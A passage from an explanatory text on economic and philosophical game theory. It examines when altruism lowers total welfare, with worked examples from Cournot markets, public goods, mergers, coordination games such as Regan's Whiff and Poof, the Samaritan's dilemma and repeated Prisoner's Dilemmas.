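Milchtaich's theorem for symmetric games applies when everyone's r rises gradually and equally and the equilibrium strategy changes continuously with it. W then rises if the strategies along the way are stable and falls if they are definitely unstable. All players get the same material payoff in these equilibria, so they all gain or all lose.

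The proof resembles that of the fixed-actions result. Take two weights r < s ≤ 1, with equilibrium strategies y(r) and y(s). Let A be the movers' total gain when players with weight r switch one at a time from y(r) to y(s). Let B be the movers' total gain when players with weight s switch back the other way. Both gains include the altruistic part of the players' preferences. In the combination (1 − s)A + (1 − r)B, the terms for the players' own material payoffs cancel, as they did before, and what remains is

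(1 − s)A + (1 − r)B = −(s − r) × (W at y(s) − W at y(r)).

If both strategies are stable, A and B are negative, so W is higher at y(s). Unlike in the earlier proof, A and B cover moves by both players, so the result accounts for the other player's response.

Stability covers only nearby strategies, so this argument works when s is close to r. Milchtaich extends it to larger changes by taking many small steps along the path, which is why he requires the equilibrium to move continuously.

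### A market with two equilibria

His first example is a Cournot market, in which two firms choose their quantities at the same time and the price depends on the total, Q. Production is free and the price is

[(Q + 0.4) ln(Q + 1.4)]^(−3/2).

Here, W is the firms' combined revenue. When both firms are selfish, there are two equilibria, one at 1.26 units per firm and the other at 3.89.

| | Output per firm, r = 0 | Output per firm, r = 0.01 | Profit per firm, r = 0 | Profit per firm, r = 0.01 |
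|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-output equilibrium | 1.26 | 1.06 | 0.159 | 0.187 |
| High-output equilibrium | 3.89 | 5.19 | 0.050 | 0.038 |

Altruism makes each firm want to produce less at any output by its rival, because extra output lowers the price the rival gets. At the low-output equilibrium, the reaction slope is below 1, so both firms settle at a lower output. At the high-output equilibrium, the slope is above 1, so a firm wants to add more than one unit for each unit its rival adds. Both firms must then produce more to offset the altruistic wish to cut back, and profits fall.

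Firms that started at the high-output equilibrium would be unlikely to raise their output as that equilibrium rises, though. At the old output of 3.89, both would now prefer to produce less. If each kept responding to the other's latest output, they would move down to the low-output equilibrium and earn more than before. Altruism lowers profits here only if we compare two unstable equilibria, which the firms would not return to after a slight disturbance.

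### A public good with many contributors

In Milchtaich's other main example, a very large number of people each have one unit of a private good and choose how much of it to contribute to a public good. If the average contribution is y, everyone receives a benefit of φ(y), and a person who contributes x has a material payoff of φ(y) − x. Because φ′ > 1, everyone's benefit grows by more than the average contribution does, so W rises with y.

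No single contribution changes y noticeably in such a large group. Milchtaich therefore assumes that an altruist values a contribution at its marginal product, φ′(y), as though a small but representative part of the population made it. Contributing one more unit costs 1 − r in the altruist's objective and adds rφ′(y). People are indifferent when

φ′(y) = 1/r − 1.

A rise in r lowers the right-hand side, so φ′ must fall too. If φ is concave, meaning that additional contributions become less productive, y has to rise. If φ is convex, meaning that additional contributions become more productive, y has to fall.

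When r = 0.25, the concave function φ(y) = 4y − y² and the convex function φ(y) = 2y + y² both give an equilibrium at y = 0.5. When r = 0.3, contributions in the concave case rise to 0.83, and the average material payoff rises from 1.25 to 1.81. In the convex case, contributions fall to 0.17, and the payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.19.

The equilibrium in the convex case is again unstable. If contributions are at 0.5 when r rises to 0.3, another unit adds 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 to the altruist's objective and subtracts 0.7, so everybody wants to give more. This raises the marginal product further, and contributions grow until everyone gives everything. Two other equilibria already existed at r = 0.25, one in which everyone gives everything and one in which nobody gives anything. The equilibrium with no giving disappears once r exceeds 1/3, because even the first contribution is then worth making.

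### A single equilibrium that altruism makes worse

Both examples have more than one equilibrium, and altruism lowers W only at the unstable ones, which people would tend to leave. We would expect this when actions are single numbers. *Symmetric Stability in Symmetric Games* (2016) proves that, in regular games of this type, having only one symmetric equilibrium is equivalent to stability when all players adjust alike. So with two players in identical positions, a unique symmetric equilibrium is good evidence that a joint rise in altruism will help.

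When players randomise among three or more options, uniqueness is no longer enough. Milchtaich gives a variant of rock-paper-scissors with the row player's payoffs shown below and the column player's as their mirror image.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plays A** | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| **Plays B** | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Plays C** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

For every r between −1 and 0.5, the only equilibrium has both players choosing at random among all three actions, with probabilities that change with r. Selfish players each get an average of 0.069. With r = 0.25 they get 0.058, and with r = −0.5, which is considerable spite, they get 0.074.

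Milchtaich's theorem doesn't apply here because this equilibrium is neither stable nor definitely unstable in his sense. Some small joint shifts create incentives to return, while others create incentives to go further. But a population might well settle at this equilibrium. Under the *replicator dynamics*, a standard model in which actions that do better than average become more common, the population approaches it from any starting mix that contains all three actions. If people learn this way and judge actions by their altruistic preferences, more altruism would leave everyone materially worse off in the long run.

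Milchtaich expects such cases to be rare among animals that play games with their relatives. His earlier paper *Comparative statics of games between relatives* (2006) shows that closer relatedness cannot reduce fitness along a path of evolutionarily stable strategies, which do better than any rare alternative. In games like this one, they coincide with his statically stable strategies. Natural selection should remove the equilibria where relatedness does harm, because mutants can invade them. There is no guarantee that these equilibria will disappear among people who imitate or learn by other rules.

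### Substitutes and complements change places

The previous section showed that when both actions help others, one agent's altruism can do harm only if the actions are substitutes. When two agents in identical positions become more altruistic together, substitutes instead prevent harm. If one player's switch to a new strategy makes the same switch less attractive to the other, the second player to switch can't gain enough to offset the first's loss. Every symmetric equilibrium is therefore stable, and Milchtaich shows that a higher r then cannot lower W. This holds for large moves as well as small ones, so there is no need to trace a continuous path.

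He applies this to Cournot markets with two identical firms. If total revenue is a concave function of total output, so that each additional unit adds less revenue than the one before, mutual altruism never lowers the firms' profits compared with selfishness. The market from earlier sections, with a price of 12 minus total output, meets this condition. If each firm gives the other's profit a weight of 0.5, each makes 3.43 units and together they earn 35.27. They earn 34.56 together when only one firm is altruistic in this way, and 32 when both are selfish.

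When actions are complements, the second player may gain from following the first, which is how the harmful equilibria in the Cournot and public-good examples arise. Milchtaich finds that in games with two players and two actions, if the actions are complements and players randomise between them in equilibrium, a joint rise in altruism either lowers their payoffs or leaves them unchanged. Such an equilibrium is unstable, because a slight change in one player's probabilities gives the other a reason to stop randomising and move fully in the same direction.

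The reassuring result about substitutes applies only to equilibria in which both players do the same thing, and it tests them only against equal shifts by both players. If each player cuts back by two units for every unit the other adds, the symmetric equilibrium passes this test, but a small difference between the players would grow until one contributed most of the total. An equilibrium with unequal roles has to meet the stricter condition on H, even when the players are identical.

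### When behaviour changes in jumps

The results about gradual change all assume an equilibrium that moves continuously with r. But many decisions, such as whether to take a job or sign a contract, have no intermediate options. In Corts's example with such choices, partial altruism lowers W without any coordination problem. The following invented game has the same totals as that example, 80 before the change and 72 after. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

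| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 50, 30 | 22, 26 |
| **Bottom** | 48, 40 | 18, 54 |

A selfish row player prefers Top whatever the column player does, and a selfish column player does best by playing Left against Top. The only equilibrium is therefore (Top, Left), where W is 80.

Now let both players have a weight of 1/3. If the column player plays Left, the row player loses 2 by moving from Top to Bottom but gives the column player 10, so the row player moves. It would also move if the column player played Right. If the column player stayed at Left, W would rise to 88, the highest total in the table. But once the row player is at Bottom, the column player gains 14 by switching to Right, while the row player loses 30. The column player counts that loss as only 10, so it switches and W falls to 72. Bottom and Right is again the only equilibrium.

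In the quadratic example at the start of this section, agent 2 responded immediately to its own growing altruism, and this more than made up for the harm from agent 1's change. Here the column player's altruism has no effect until r passes 7/15, where the row player's loss of 30, weighted by r, outweighs the column player's own gain of 14. Until then, the joint change has the same result as a change in the row player alone. Beyond 7/15, the column player stays at Left and W reaches 88.

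If each player can only choose one of the two actions, the equilibrium can't move continuously from one outcome to another, because the outcomes are separate points. Allowing the players to randomise doesn't solve the problem. Top and Left is an equilibrium as long as r is at most 1/5, and Bottom and Right becomes one when r reaches 1/7. Between those values there is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. It connects the other two, but following it from Top and Left to Bottom and Right would require r to fall from 1/5 back to 1/7, so there is no continuous path between them along which r only rises.

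Milchtaich also has a theorem for jumps between any two values of r. If the equilibria at both values are *globally* stable, W cannot be lower at the higher r. Global stability means that when players switch one at a time from the equilibrium to any other combination of strategies, the movers lose on average. *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich 2023) averages over every order in which the players could move.

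Neither equilibrium in the game above is globally stable. Suppose the selfish players move from Top and Left to Bottom and Right. If the row player moves first, it loses 2 and the column player then gains 14, a total of +12. If the column player moves first, it loses 4 and the row player then loses another 4, a total of −8. The average is +2, but it must be negative for the equilibrium to be globally stable. At r = 1/3, the average for the reverse move is +1.33, which is also positive.

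Global stability is a demanding condition. It adds up different players' gains, so it needs the same common unit as W, and it allows moves that hurt the player who makes them. In both equilibria of this game, either player would lose by switching alone, so neither has a reason to start the move that makes the equilibrium fail the test. Players may therefore stay at an equilibrium that fails it. Two selfish people would probably stay at Top and Left, and two mildly altruistic people would probably stay at Bottom and Right, where they get 8 less in total than the selfish pair.

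### When only some of the agents change

Altruism can also spread through only part of a group, and this can leave the altruists worse off. Suppose three firms have no costs and face a price of 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. If all are selfish, each produces 1/4 and earns 0.0625. Now suppose two of them value each other's profit as much as their own but still ignore the third firm's. The pair acts as a single firm competing with the third, so the pair and the third firm each produce 1/3 and earn 0.111. The pair's combined profit has fallen by 0.014, from 0.125 to 0.111.

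Salant, Switzer and Reynolds discovered this result for merging companies in *Losses from Merger* (1980), published in 1983 as *Losses From Horizontal Merger*. They split the effect into two parts. If the outsider kept making 1/4, the partners would cut their joint output from 1/2 to 3/8 and earn 0.141, more than before. But the outsider responds to this cut by expanding its output to 1/3, which lowers the partners' profit to 0.111.

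Partial concern doesn't help them either. If the two partners give each other's profit a weight of r, their combined profit is

(1 + r) / (2(2 + r)²),

which is highest at r = 0 and falls as r rises towards 1.

For identical firms with constant costs and a straight-line demand curve, Salant and colleagues show that a merger of two firms always lowers their combined profit if any other firms remain. A larger merger does the same unless it includes at least 80% of the industry. A merger of four firms out of five exactly breaks even, and in a twelve-firm industry, a merger of seven loses more than a merger of two. A merger of all the firms always raises their total profit, which goes from 0.1875 to 0.25 in the three-firm market.

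The two partners earn less, but the outsider's profit rises from 0.0625 to 0.111, and the three firms' combined profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.222. Salant and colleagues note that industry profit always rises after such a merger. If W includes customers, it falls from 0.469 to 0.444, as it did in the two-firm market.

The partners' loss depends on how they compete. Salant and colleagues assume that a merged firm takes its rivals' output as given, even though its rivals will respond to what it does. They point out that a merged firm would never lose by merging if it anticipated this response and committed to its output first. Cost savings could also make a merger worthwhile.

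A group whose members care about one another can do worse than a group of selfish people if outsiders exploit its restraint, even when everyone would benefit if all shared that concern. The harm also does not necessarily shrink as altruism spreads through a population. According to *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, the worst case on certain road networks arises when exactly half of the drivers are altruistic.

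## Coordination failures and excessive sacrifice among altruists

Partners who care only about each other can lose out to a selfish outsider. If every agent has an altruism weight of 1, there are no selfish outsiders, and all the agents maximise the same thing, W. The best outcome is then always a Nash equilibrium, because W is already as high as it can be and no agent can raise it by changing its action alone.

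Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, gives this proof for act-utilitarianism, the view that each person should do whatever has the best consequences given how everyone else behaves. But he also shows that there can be other, worse equilibria. In his example, Whiff and Poof each have a button. W is 10 if both push, 6 if neither pushes and 0 if only one does. If Poof doesn't push, Whiff does best by not pushing, and vice versa. So both can do what act-utilitarianism requires and still end up with a W of 6.

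The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1973 that this wouldn't happen. He thought two rational, well-meaning people who knew this about each other would reach the best outcome even without talking. Regan agrees that both should obviously push, but points out that Mackie never uses the act-utilitarian principle in his argument. Under that principle, Whiff should push if Poof pushes and not push if Poof doesn't, but the principle gives him no basis for expecting one or the other.

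Whiff might think Poof is equally likely to push or not. He would then expect 5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so he would push, and so would Poof. But this result depends on the numbers. Suppose that W is 5 instead of 0 if only Whiff pushes. Whiff now expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so he pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so he doesn't. W is then 5, which is worse than in either equilibrium.

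### Coordination problems that selfish agents don't have

Regan's button example gives only totals, so we can't tell from it whether selfish people would have done any better. In an example from Corts's *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*, selfish people are sure to reach the best outcome and altruists are not.

Two students decide whether to study for an exam. If both study, each gets 2. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one studies, that student gets 2 and the other gets −4. A selfish student always studies, because studying gives 2 whatever the other does and not studying gives at most 0. Two selfish students therefore reach the best possible total, 4.

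Now suppose both students have an altruism weight of 1. If only one studies, W is −2, so a student who expects the other not to study would rather not study either. If p is the probability that the other studies, a full altruist expects a W of

4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2

from studying and −2p from not studying. Studying is better only if p is at least 1/4. Two students who are pessimistic enough about each other will both stay away from their books, and W will be 0 instead of 4.

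The students don't have to be fully altruistic for this to happen. If the other student isn't studying, a student with weight r gets 2 − 4r from studying and 0 from not studying. When r exceeds 1/2, it is therefore an equilibrium for neither student to study.

Corts uses *rationalizability*, a weaker prediction than Nash equilibrium because it doesn't require the players' beliefs to be correct. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief that gives weight only to actions the other player could justify in the same way. With two players, we can find these actions by crossing out every action that does worse than some alternative (possibly a random mixture) whatever the other player does, then repeating this with the remaining actions. For selfish students, only studying is rationalizable. For full altruists, both actions are rationalizable, so any of the four combinations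 can occur, including the one with a W of −2.

In the exam example, altruism could only do harm, because the selfish students were already at the best outcome. Altruism can also make a better outcome achievable while risking a worse one. Suppose two hikers on opposite banks of a loud river have eaten different poisonous berries. Each has one dose of an antidote that works better on the other's poison, and can either swallow it or throw it across. If both swallow, each gets a payoff of 2. If both throw, each gets 3. If only one throws, the thrower has no antidote and gets −4, while the other has two doses and gets 4.

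Selfish hikers both swallow, so W is 4. Full altruists reach a W of 6 if both throw but 0 if only one does, which is worse than the selfish outcome. If p is the probability that the other hiker throws, throwing gives an expected W of 6p and swallowing gives 4(1 − p). A full altruist therefore throws only if p is at least 0.4.

In a symmetric game like these, where two full altruists want to do the same thing, the threshold for the better action is always below 1/2, so people who are unsure about each other but have no reason for pessimism will choose it. Larger groups can require much more confidence. Suppose a project is worth 100 if everyone takes part and nothing otherwise, and each person who takes part loses 2. With two full altruists, each joins if the other is at least 2% likely to. With ten who decide independently, each joins only if every other person is at least 65% likely to,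 because all nine others must take part.

### When altruism has to help

Corts classifies the symmetric games with two players and two actions. For full altruists, what happens depends on the total W when both players take the first action, when both take the second, and when they take different actions.

If W when the players choose different actions lies between its values for the two outcomes where they choose the same action, one action is best for a full altruist whatever the other player does, so both players take it and reach the highest W. Full altruism can't do harm here, and it helps whenever selfish players would have reached a lower W. The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section is such a game, with W equal to 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 if only one player defects and 2 for mutual defection.

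If W is lower when the players choose different actions than when both choose the same action, whichever action that is, each player wants to match the other, as in the exam and hiker examples. If W is higher when they choose different actions than in either matching case, each wants to do the opposite of the other. Two polite people at a narrow door have the second problem, since each is happy to go second but somebody has to go first.

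In these games, partial altruism can lower W only if there is a coordination problem. If each player has an action that is best whatever the other does, both before and after their altruism increases, the resulting equilibria are globally stable, so Milchtaich's theorem about jumps rules out a fall in W. Corts's case of harm without a coordination problem therefore had to involve players in different positions.

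### Caring more about others than about oneself

Altruists can also give another agent's payoff more weight than their own. At the extreme, each agent cares only about the other's payoff. *Berge equilibrium, altruism and social welfare* (Haller, 2024) studies this case. With two players, a *Berge equilibrium* is a pair of actions in which each player's action is best for the other player, given the other player's action. It is the same as a Nash equilibrium of the game with the players' payoffs swapped.

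Haller describes a couple who own one ticket to a sold-out concert. Each decides whether to go out or stay in. If both go out, they have dinner and go to a disco, and each gets a payoff of 4. If both stay in, each gets 3. If only one goes out, that person uses the ticket and gets 8, while the other stays home alone and gets 2.

Selfish partners both go out, because going out is better for each whatever the other does. Partners who care only about each other both stay in, each hoping to free the ticket for the other, so nobody goes to the concert and each gets 3 instead of the 4 that selfish partners get. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in reverse, because swapping the players' payoffs turns it into an ordinary one.

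Between these extremes, staying in is better once r exceeds 1/2 if the other partner is going out, but only once r exceeds 5 if the other partner is staying in.

| Altruism weight of both partners | What each wants to do | W |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Go out | 8 |
| Between 1/2 and 5 | The opposite of the other | 10 if they manage it; 8 if both go out, 6 if both stay in |
| Above 5 | Stay in | 6 |

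So equal concern makes the best outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, while extreme concern rules it out. A one-sided change produces a better outcome here than a joint one. If only one partner cares exclusively about the other, that partner stays in, the selfish one goes to the concert, and W is 10. Haller records a payoff of 8 for each, because he counts the altruist's satisfaction at the other's enjoyment, but the altruist's material payoff falls from 4 to 2.

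Haller explains the loss in the reversed Prisoner's Dilemma by saying that each altruist's sacrifice takes more from them than it gives the other. This isn't true of every sacrifice in the concert example. If both were going out and one decides to stay in, that person loses 2 and the partner gains 4. The harm comes when the partner stays in too, losing 5 while the first person gains only 1. His explanation better fits a simpler game in which each person can give up 3 to bring the other 2. If both do so, each ends up worse off by 1.

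O. Henry's "The Gift of the Magi" is a more complicated case. Della sells her hair to buy a chain for Jim's watch, while Jim sells the watch to buy combs for Della's hair. Suppose that selling lowers the seller's payoff by 3, and that a gift adds 4 to the recipient's payoff if the recipient still has the thing it goes with and 0 otherwise. Then W is 0 if neither sells, 1 if only one does and −6 if both do. A spouse with a weight of 1 should sell only if the other is at least 7/8 likely not to. If both sell, at least one of them has guessed wrong. But a spouse who cared only about the other would have no reason to regret selling, even after learning that the other had sold too, because keeping the treasure would have benefited only its owner.

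In two-player games, neither caring only about others nor caring only about oneself is always better, because swapping the players' payoffs turns any game in which one does better into a game in which the other does. Haller reports a classification by Colman and colleagues of the 12 types of symmetric game in which both players rank the four outcomes without ties. In six types, the Nash and Berge equilibria are the same. Two others, the Prisoner's Dilemma and its reverse, each have one Nash equilibrium and one different Berge equilibrium.

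With more than two players, a Berge equilibrium requires that, for each player, all the others together do what is best for that player. This is often impossible, because an action that helps one person can hurt another. Haller gives a three-player game with two Nash equilibria, one with payoffs of 3, 1 and 1 and the other with payoffs of 1/2 each. The better one is not a Berge equilibrium, because player 3's action helps player 1 but hurts player 2. At the worse one, any change in the others' actions would hurt each player, so it is a Berge equilibrium, and the game has no other.

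### Aims that defeat themselves

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if it is certain that, when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are worse achieved than if nobody had followed it. For example, suppose two parents each want their own child to do well, and each can give either 2 units of benefit to their own child or 3 to the other parent's child. If both help their own child, each child gets 2, but if both help the other's child, each gets 3.

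The parents aren't selfish, but they have different aims, as do the couple with the concert ticket. Each partner wants the other to be as well off as possible, and because both are this devoted, each gets 3 instead of 4. If the parents or the partners all aimed at W instead, they could all succeed without defeating that aim, because the best outcome is always an equilibrium. But they could still end up at a worse equilibrium, as Whiff and Poof can.

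### What it takes to agree on a plan

The natural reply is that altruists should talk to each other. If Whiff and Poof both want the highest W, neither has a reason to mislead the other, so they can agree to push and then do it.

Regan argues that even an agreement doesn't guarantee that Whiff and Poof will both push. Each should keep the agreement if the other will and break it if the other won't, so both breaking it is still an equilibrium. The agreement helps only if it makes each expect the other to push, which it will where people generally keep their agreements. Where they generally don't, keeping a single agreement may do no good. Regan concludes that act-utilitarianism doesn't guarantee that people will develop a useful practice of keeping agreements. This is a serious complaint if we want a moral theory that guarantees good results by itself, but it matters less if we only want to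 predict what altruists will do, since most people live in societies that already have such a practice.

Talking helps less when altruism is partial. Suppose the hikers can talk across the river. Once r exceeds 1/7, both throwing their doses is an equilibrium. But if r is below 1/3, a hiker who plans to swallow still wants the other to throw, and so has a reason to promise to throw whether or not the promise is sincere. Above 1/3, a hiker who plans to swallow would rather the other swallowed too, so a promise to throw is more believable.

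Sometimes people can't make an agreement at all. Regan discusses a case from the philosopher Gerald Barnes and adds numbers to it. A dictator rules 1,000 people and will fall if at least 500 of them rise up together. If fewer do, he will execute them. His secret police catch anyone who tries to organise a revolt. If nobody else is going to act, an altruist who rises up will be executed without bringing him down. The dictator can therefore stay in power even if everyone wants what is best for all.

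People can often coordinate without talking if one option stands out. In the rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) argues that this solves most cases like Whiff and Poof's. Each can predict that the other will aim for the best outcome because it stands out, and under act-utilitarianism, each should then do the same. He thinks Regan's objection concerns which acts are right given all the facts, while people have to decide based on what they have reason to believe.

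The option that stands out isn't always the best one. In Parfit's rescue example, two people each choose among three actions. They save nine lives if both choose A, ten if both choose B, ten if both choose C and none if their choices differ. They can't tell whether to coordinate on B or C, so A becomes the obvious choice. Misleading evidence can also lead them to a worse outcome, for example if a joker tells each of them that the other will choose something worse. Parfit accepts these failures because he thinks ignoring what we believe about others would usually make things worse.

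Regan's own theory, *co-operative utilitarianism*, is the fullest version of the shared-plan reply. It requires each person to be ready to co-operate, find out who else is willing and able to, and predict what everyone outside that group will do. The members then work out the best plan for their group given those predictions, and each does their part. If Whiff and Poof are both co-operators, they push. If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff is a group of one and shouldn't push either. Under a simpler rule, such as "do your part in the best plan for everyone", Whiff would push alone and bring W down to 0.

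Regan calls a theory *adaptable* if the people who follow it, however many there are, always produce the best outcome they can together, given what everyone else does. He proves that a theory can't be adaptable if it only specifies which acts people should do. Co-operative utilitarianism therefore also requires certain motives and beliefs. Two selfish people who both pushed because they had misunderstood their own interests would get 10, but Regan wouldn't say that they had co-operated.

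Hayward (2023) argues in *Doing Our “Best”?* that we can't treat other people's behaviour as fixed when we work out what morality requires, because what they do depends partly on what they think they ought to do. He also argues that moral agents can make better outcomes available by thinking of their options collectively than they could as strict act-utilitarians.

Regan's guarantee depends on the co-operators correctly recognising one another. They need some true beliefs, and no false ones, about what each believes about the other's beliefs, but they don't need an endless series of them. When he assesses whether the theory is adaptable, Regan also leaves out any drawbacks of following the procedure itself, such as the time it takes to find out who is willing to co-operate. In an emergency, there may not be enough time. Parfit calls the theory extremely complicated and a partial failure,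 and suggests that act-utilitarians could just add that a group acts wrongly when it could together have done better. By that standard, if neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each acts rightly but together they act wrongly. This describes their mistake, but it doesn't help either of them predict what the other will do.

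## Altruism over time: exploitation and weaker punishment

When people act one after another, those who move first predict what the others will do later. Someone's altruism can therefore change other people's behaviour before the altruist has done anything. They may spend too much because they expect the altruist to rescue them, or break an agreement because they don't expect the altruist to punish them.

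### Expecting a rescue

Suppose a son either saves part of his income or spends it all, and his mother later decides whether to help him. If he saves, his payoff is 5 and hers is 10. If he spends everything and she doesn't help, he gets 0 and she still gets 10. Helping him would lower her payoff from 10 to 8 and raise his from 0 to 6.

A selfish mother wouldn't help, so the son saves and W is 15. A mother with an altruism weight r above 1/3 helps, because 6r is then more than 2. The son can predict this, so he spends everything and gets 6, and W falls to 14. The loss comes from the son's earlier choice. Once the money is gone, the mother's help raises W from 10 to 14, in line with the fixed-actions result. Even raising her weight to 1 doesn't undo the loss, because she would still help.

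If the son's altruism rises along with hers, he stops exploiting her once the weight exceeds 1/2, because exploiting her would raise his payoff by 1 and lower hers by 2. A joint increase from selfishness therefore lowers W only if it leaves both weights between 1/3 and 1/2.

The economist James Buchanan named this problem in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted 2025). In his "active" version, the Samaritan prefers to help no matter what the recipient does. In his "passive" version, which the mother's case resembles, the Samaritan prefers not to help someone who is making an effort, but would rather help an idle person than let them go without. An article in ProMarket stresses that the essay is also about "strategic courage", the readiness to refuse help now to encourage better behaviour later.

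Buchanan didn't assume that Samaritans are altruists. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds this assumption to his model and finds that altruism alone doesn't account for the dilemma. The dilemma's different versions make sense only if the Samaritan also dislikes helping someone who gives nothing in return.

*Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* questions whether there is a dilemma. Above a certain level of altruism, the outcome that worried Buchanan is the equilibrium, but it is also *Pareto-efficient*, meaning no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for the other. The same is true of the mother and son. If he saved, she would gain 2, but he would lose 1.

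Both people can lose, though, if each is sometimes the helper and sometimes the one who spends. Suppose two sisters retire at different times, and each faces the son's choice once and the mother's choice once. If their weights are between 1/3 and 1/2, each gains 1 from her own overspending and loses 2 from her sister's. Both would be better off if they could commit to never helping.

Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, study pairs of agents who share some concern in this way, such as two relatives, a welfare office and its client, or two units of an organisation. They show that one agent may free-ride on the other's concern, and suggest compulsory social security as a remedy when the agents are individuals. In the example, it would force the son to save.

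An altruist may also take costly steps to avoid exploitation, as Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*. For instance, the mother might lock her money away at a cost of 0.5 so that she can't help her son. He would then save, and W would be 14.5. This is better than 14, but if she were selfish, he would save without her locking anything away.

### When a selfish child behaves well

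Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about altruism in families. According to his *rotten kid theorem*, selfish relatives will do what is best for the whole family if its head is altruistic enough to give them money afterwards.

Suppose a mother has an income of 100 and her son has 20, and each one's payoff is the natural logarithm of the money they end up with. If her altruism weight is 0.5, she gives him money until he has half as much as she does, which leaves her with 80 and him with 40. Now suppose the son, who cares only about himself, could gain 3 by doing something that costs her 6. If his mother were selfish, he would do it. But this mother always leaves him with a third of the family's money, and the total would fall from 120 to 117. He would end up with 39 instead of 40, so he doesn't do it.

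The mother has to be altruistic enough to give him something. With a weight of 0.2, she would want him to have a fifth of what she has, and he already does. She would give him nothing, so he would take the 3.

The theorem also needs her gifts to cover everything that matters to the son. Povey explains this condition using the set of payoffs the family could reach by moving money around. The children's actions may make this set larger or smaller, but must not change the terms on which one person's payoff can be traded for another's. Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, worked out when this holds. Roughly, it must be possible to measure payoffs so that money moves them from one person to another at the same fixed rate, whatever the children have done.

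Free time can break this condition. Suppose the son could earn another 10 by giving up free time that adds 0.1 to his payoff. The family would have 130 instead of 120, and his mother would still give him a third. The extra money would raise each of their payoffs by 0.08. After subtracting the lost free time, W would rise by 0.06, but the son's payoff would fall by 0.02. He doesn't do the extra work because his mother would share in what he earns without compensating him for the time.

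Early spending works the same way as free time. The son keeps all the pleasure of spending, and his mother's later help covers much of the cost. In both cases the altruist moves last, so moving last isn't enough to guarantee good behaviour from the others.

### Threats in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

People who deal with each other repeatedly can also deter bad behaviour by threatening to punish it. Suppose two players indefinitely repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Their *patience*, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much they value a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now.

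A well-known strategy, *grim trigger*, is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Suppose both players have weight r. Mutual cooperation is worth 3(1 + r) to each in every round. A player who defects gets 5 in that round, and the other gets 0, so the immediate gain is 5 − 3(1 + r) = 2 − 3r. In every later round, both get 1 instead of 3, which is a loss of 2(1 + r) by the altruistic preference. Cooperation pays if the gain is no larger than δ/(1 − δ) times the loss per round, or

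δ ≥ (2 − 3r) / (4 − r).

Raising r from 0 to 0.2 lowers the patience players need to sustain cooperation from 0.50 to 0.37. Altruism makes cheating less tempting, and it makes the punishment more painful for the cheater, who also minds the other player's loss.

This stops working when r exceeds 1/4. A player facing a permanent defector would then get 5r from cooperating and only 1 + r from defecting. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, so neither player believes the threat. When r is at least 2/3, the players need no threat, because cooperating is the best response to cooperation even in a single round.

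Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, analyze the same game with all payoffs doubled and conclude that when r is between 1/4 and 2/3, cooperation is not sustainable however patient the players are. In general, such a range exists if the gain from exploiting a cooperator (5 − 3 = 2 here) exceeds the loss from cooperating with a defector (1 − 0 = 1). In their example with payoffs of 10, 8, 4 and 0, the threat of punishment remains credible until r = 2/3, but players no longer need it once r reaches 1/4.

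However, Alger and Weibull consider only grim trigger, and in the gap the players have another threat. If Ann defects, Ben can defect forever while Ann goes on cooperating. This is an equilibrium of the single round because Ben prefers 5 to what mutual cooperation is worth to him, and Ann would rather get 0 while Ben gets 5 than have both of them get 1. The threat remains credible because carrying it out benefits Ben. At r = 0.5, Ann gains 0.5 once by cheating and then loses 4.5 − 2.5 = 2 in every later round, so she cooperates if δ is at least 0.2. Altruism therefore makes cooperation easier throughout this game if the players choose their threats well.

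Altruism can help even if the players are too impatient for any threat to work. Two selfish players then both defect, and W is 2 in each round. Two players in the gap each want to do the opposite of the other, and W is 5 if they do. If they can't agree on who should cooperate, they may randomise. At r = 0.4, each would cooperate with probability 0.43, and W would average 4.2. Hashidate shows that in games like this one, a player who randomises in equilibrium cooperates more often when the opponent is more altruistic. The effect is reversed in games where a player loses more by cooperating with a defector than they gain by exploiting a cooperator.

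The gap is narrower for moral agents, who consider what they would get if the other player acted as they do. In this game, their grim-trigger threat stops being credible when the weight on that consideration exceeds 1/3, and they need no threat once it reaches 1/2. Alger and Weibull write that moral agents have no gap in games of this kind, but their formulas give these two thresholds.

### A threat that altruism removes

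Some games have no replacement threat. Suppose two people play the following invented game twice. Each can cooperate (C), defect (D) or punish (P). The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | C | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 4, 4 | 0, 7 | −3, 1 |
| **D** | 7, 0 | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **P** | 1, −3 | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

For selfish players, a single round has an equilibrium in which both defect and another in which both punish. Punishing is the best reply to punishing, since it gives −1 and defecting gives −2. Over two rounds, the players can use mutual punishment as a threat. Both cooperate in the first round, and in the second they defect if nobody cheated and punish if somebody did. A player who follows this plan gets 4 + 3 = 7, while one who defects in the first round gets 7 − 1 = 6. So both follow the plan, and W is 14 over the two rounds.

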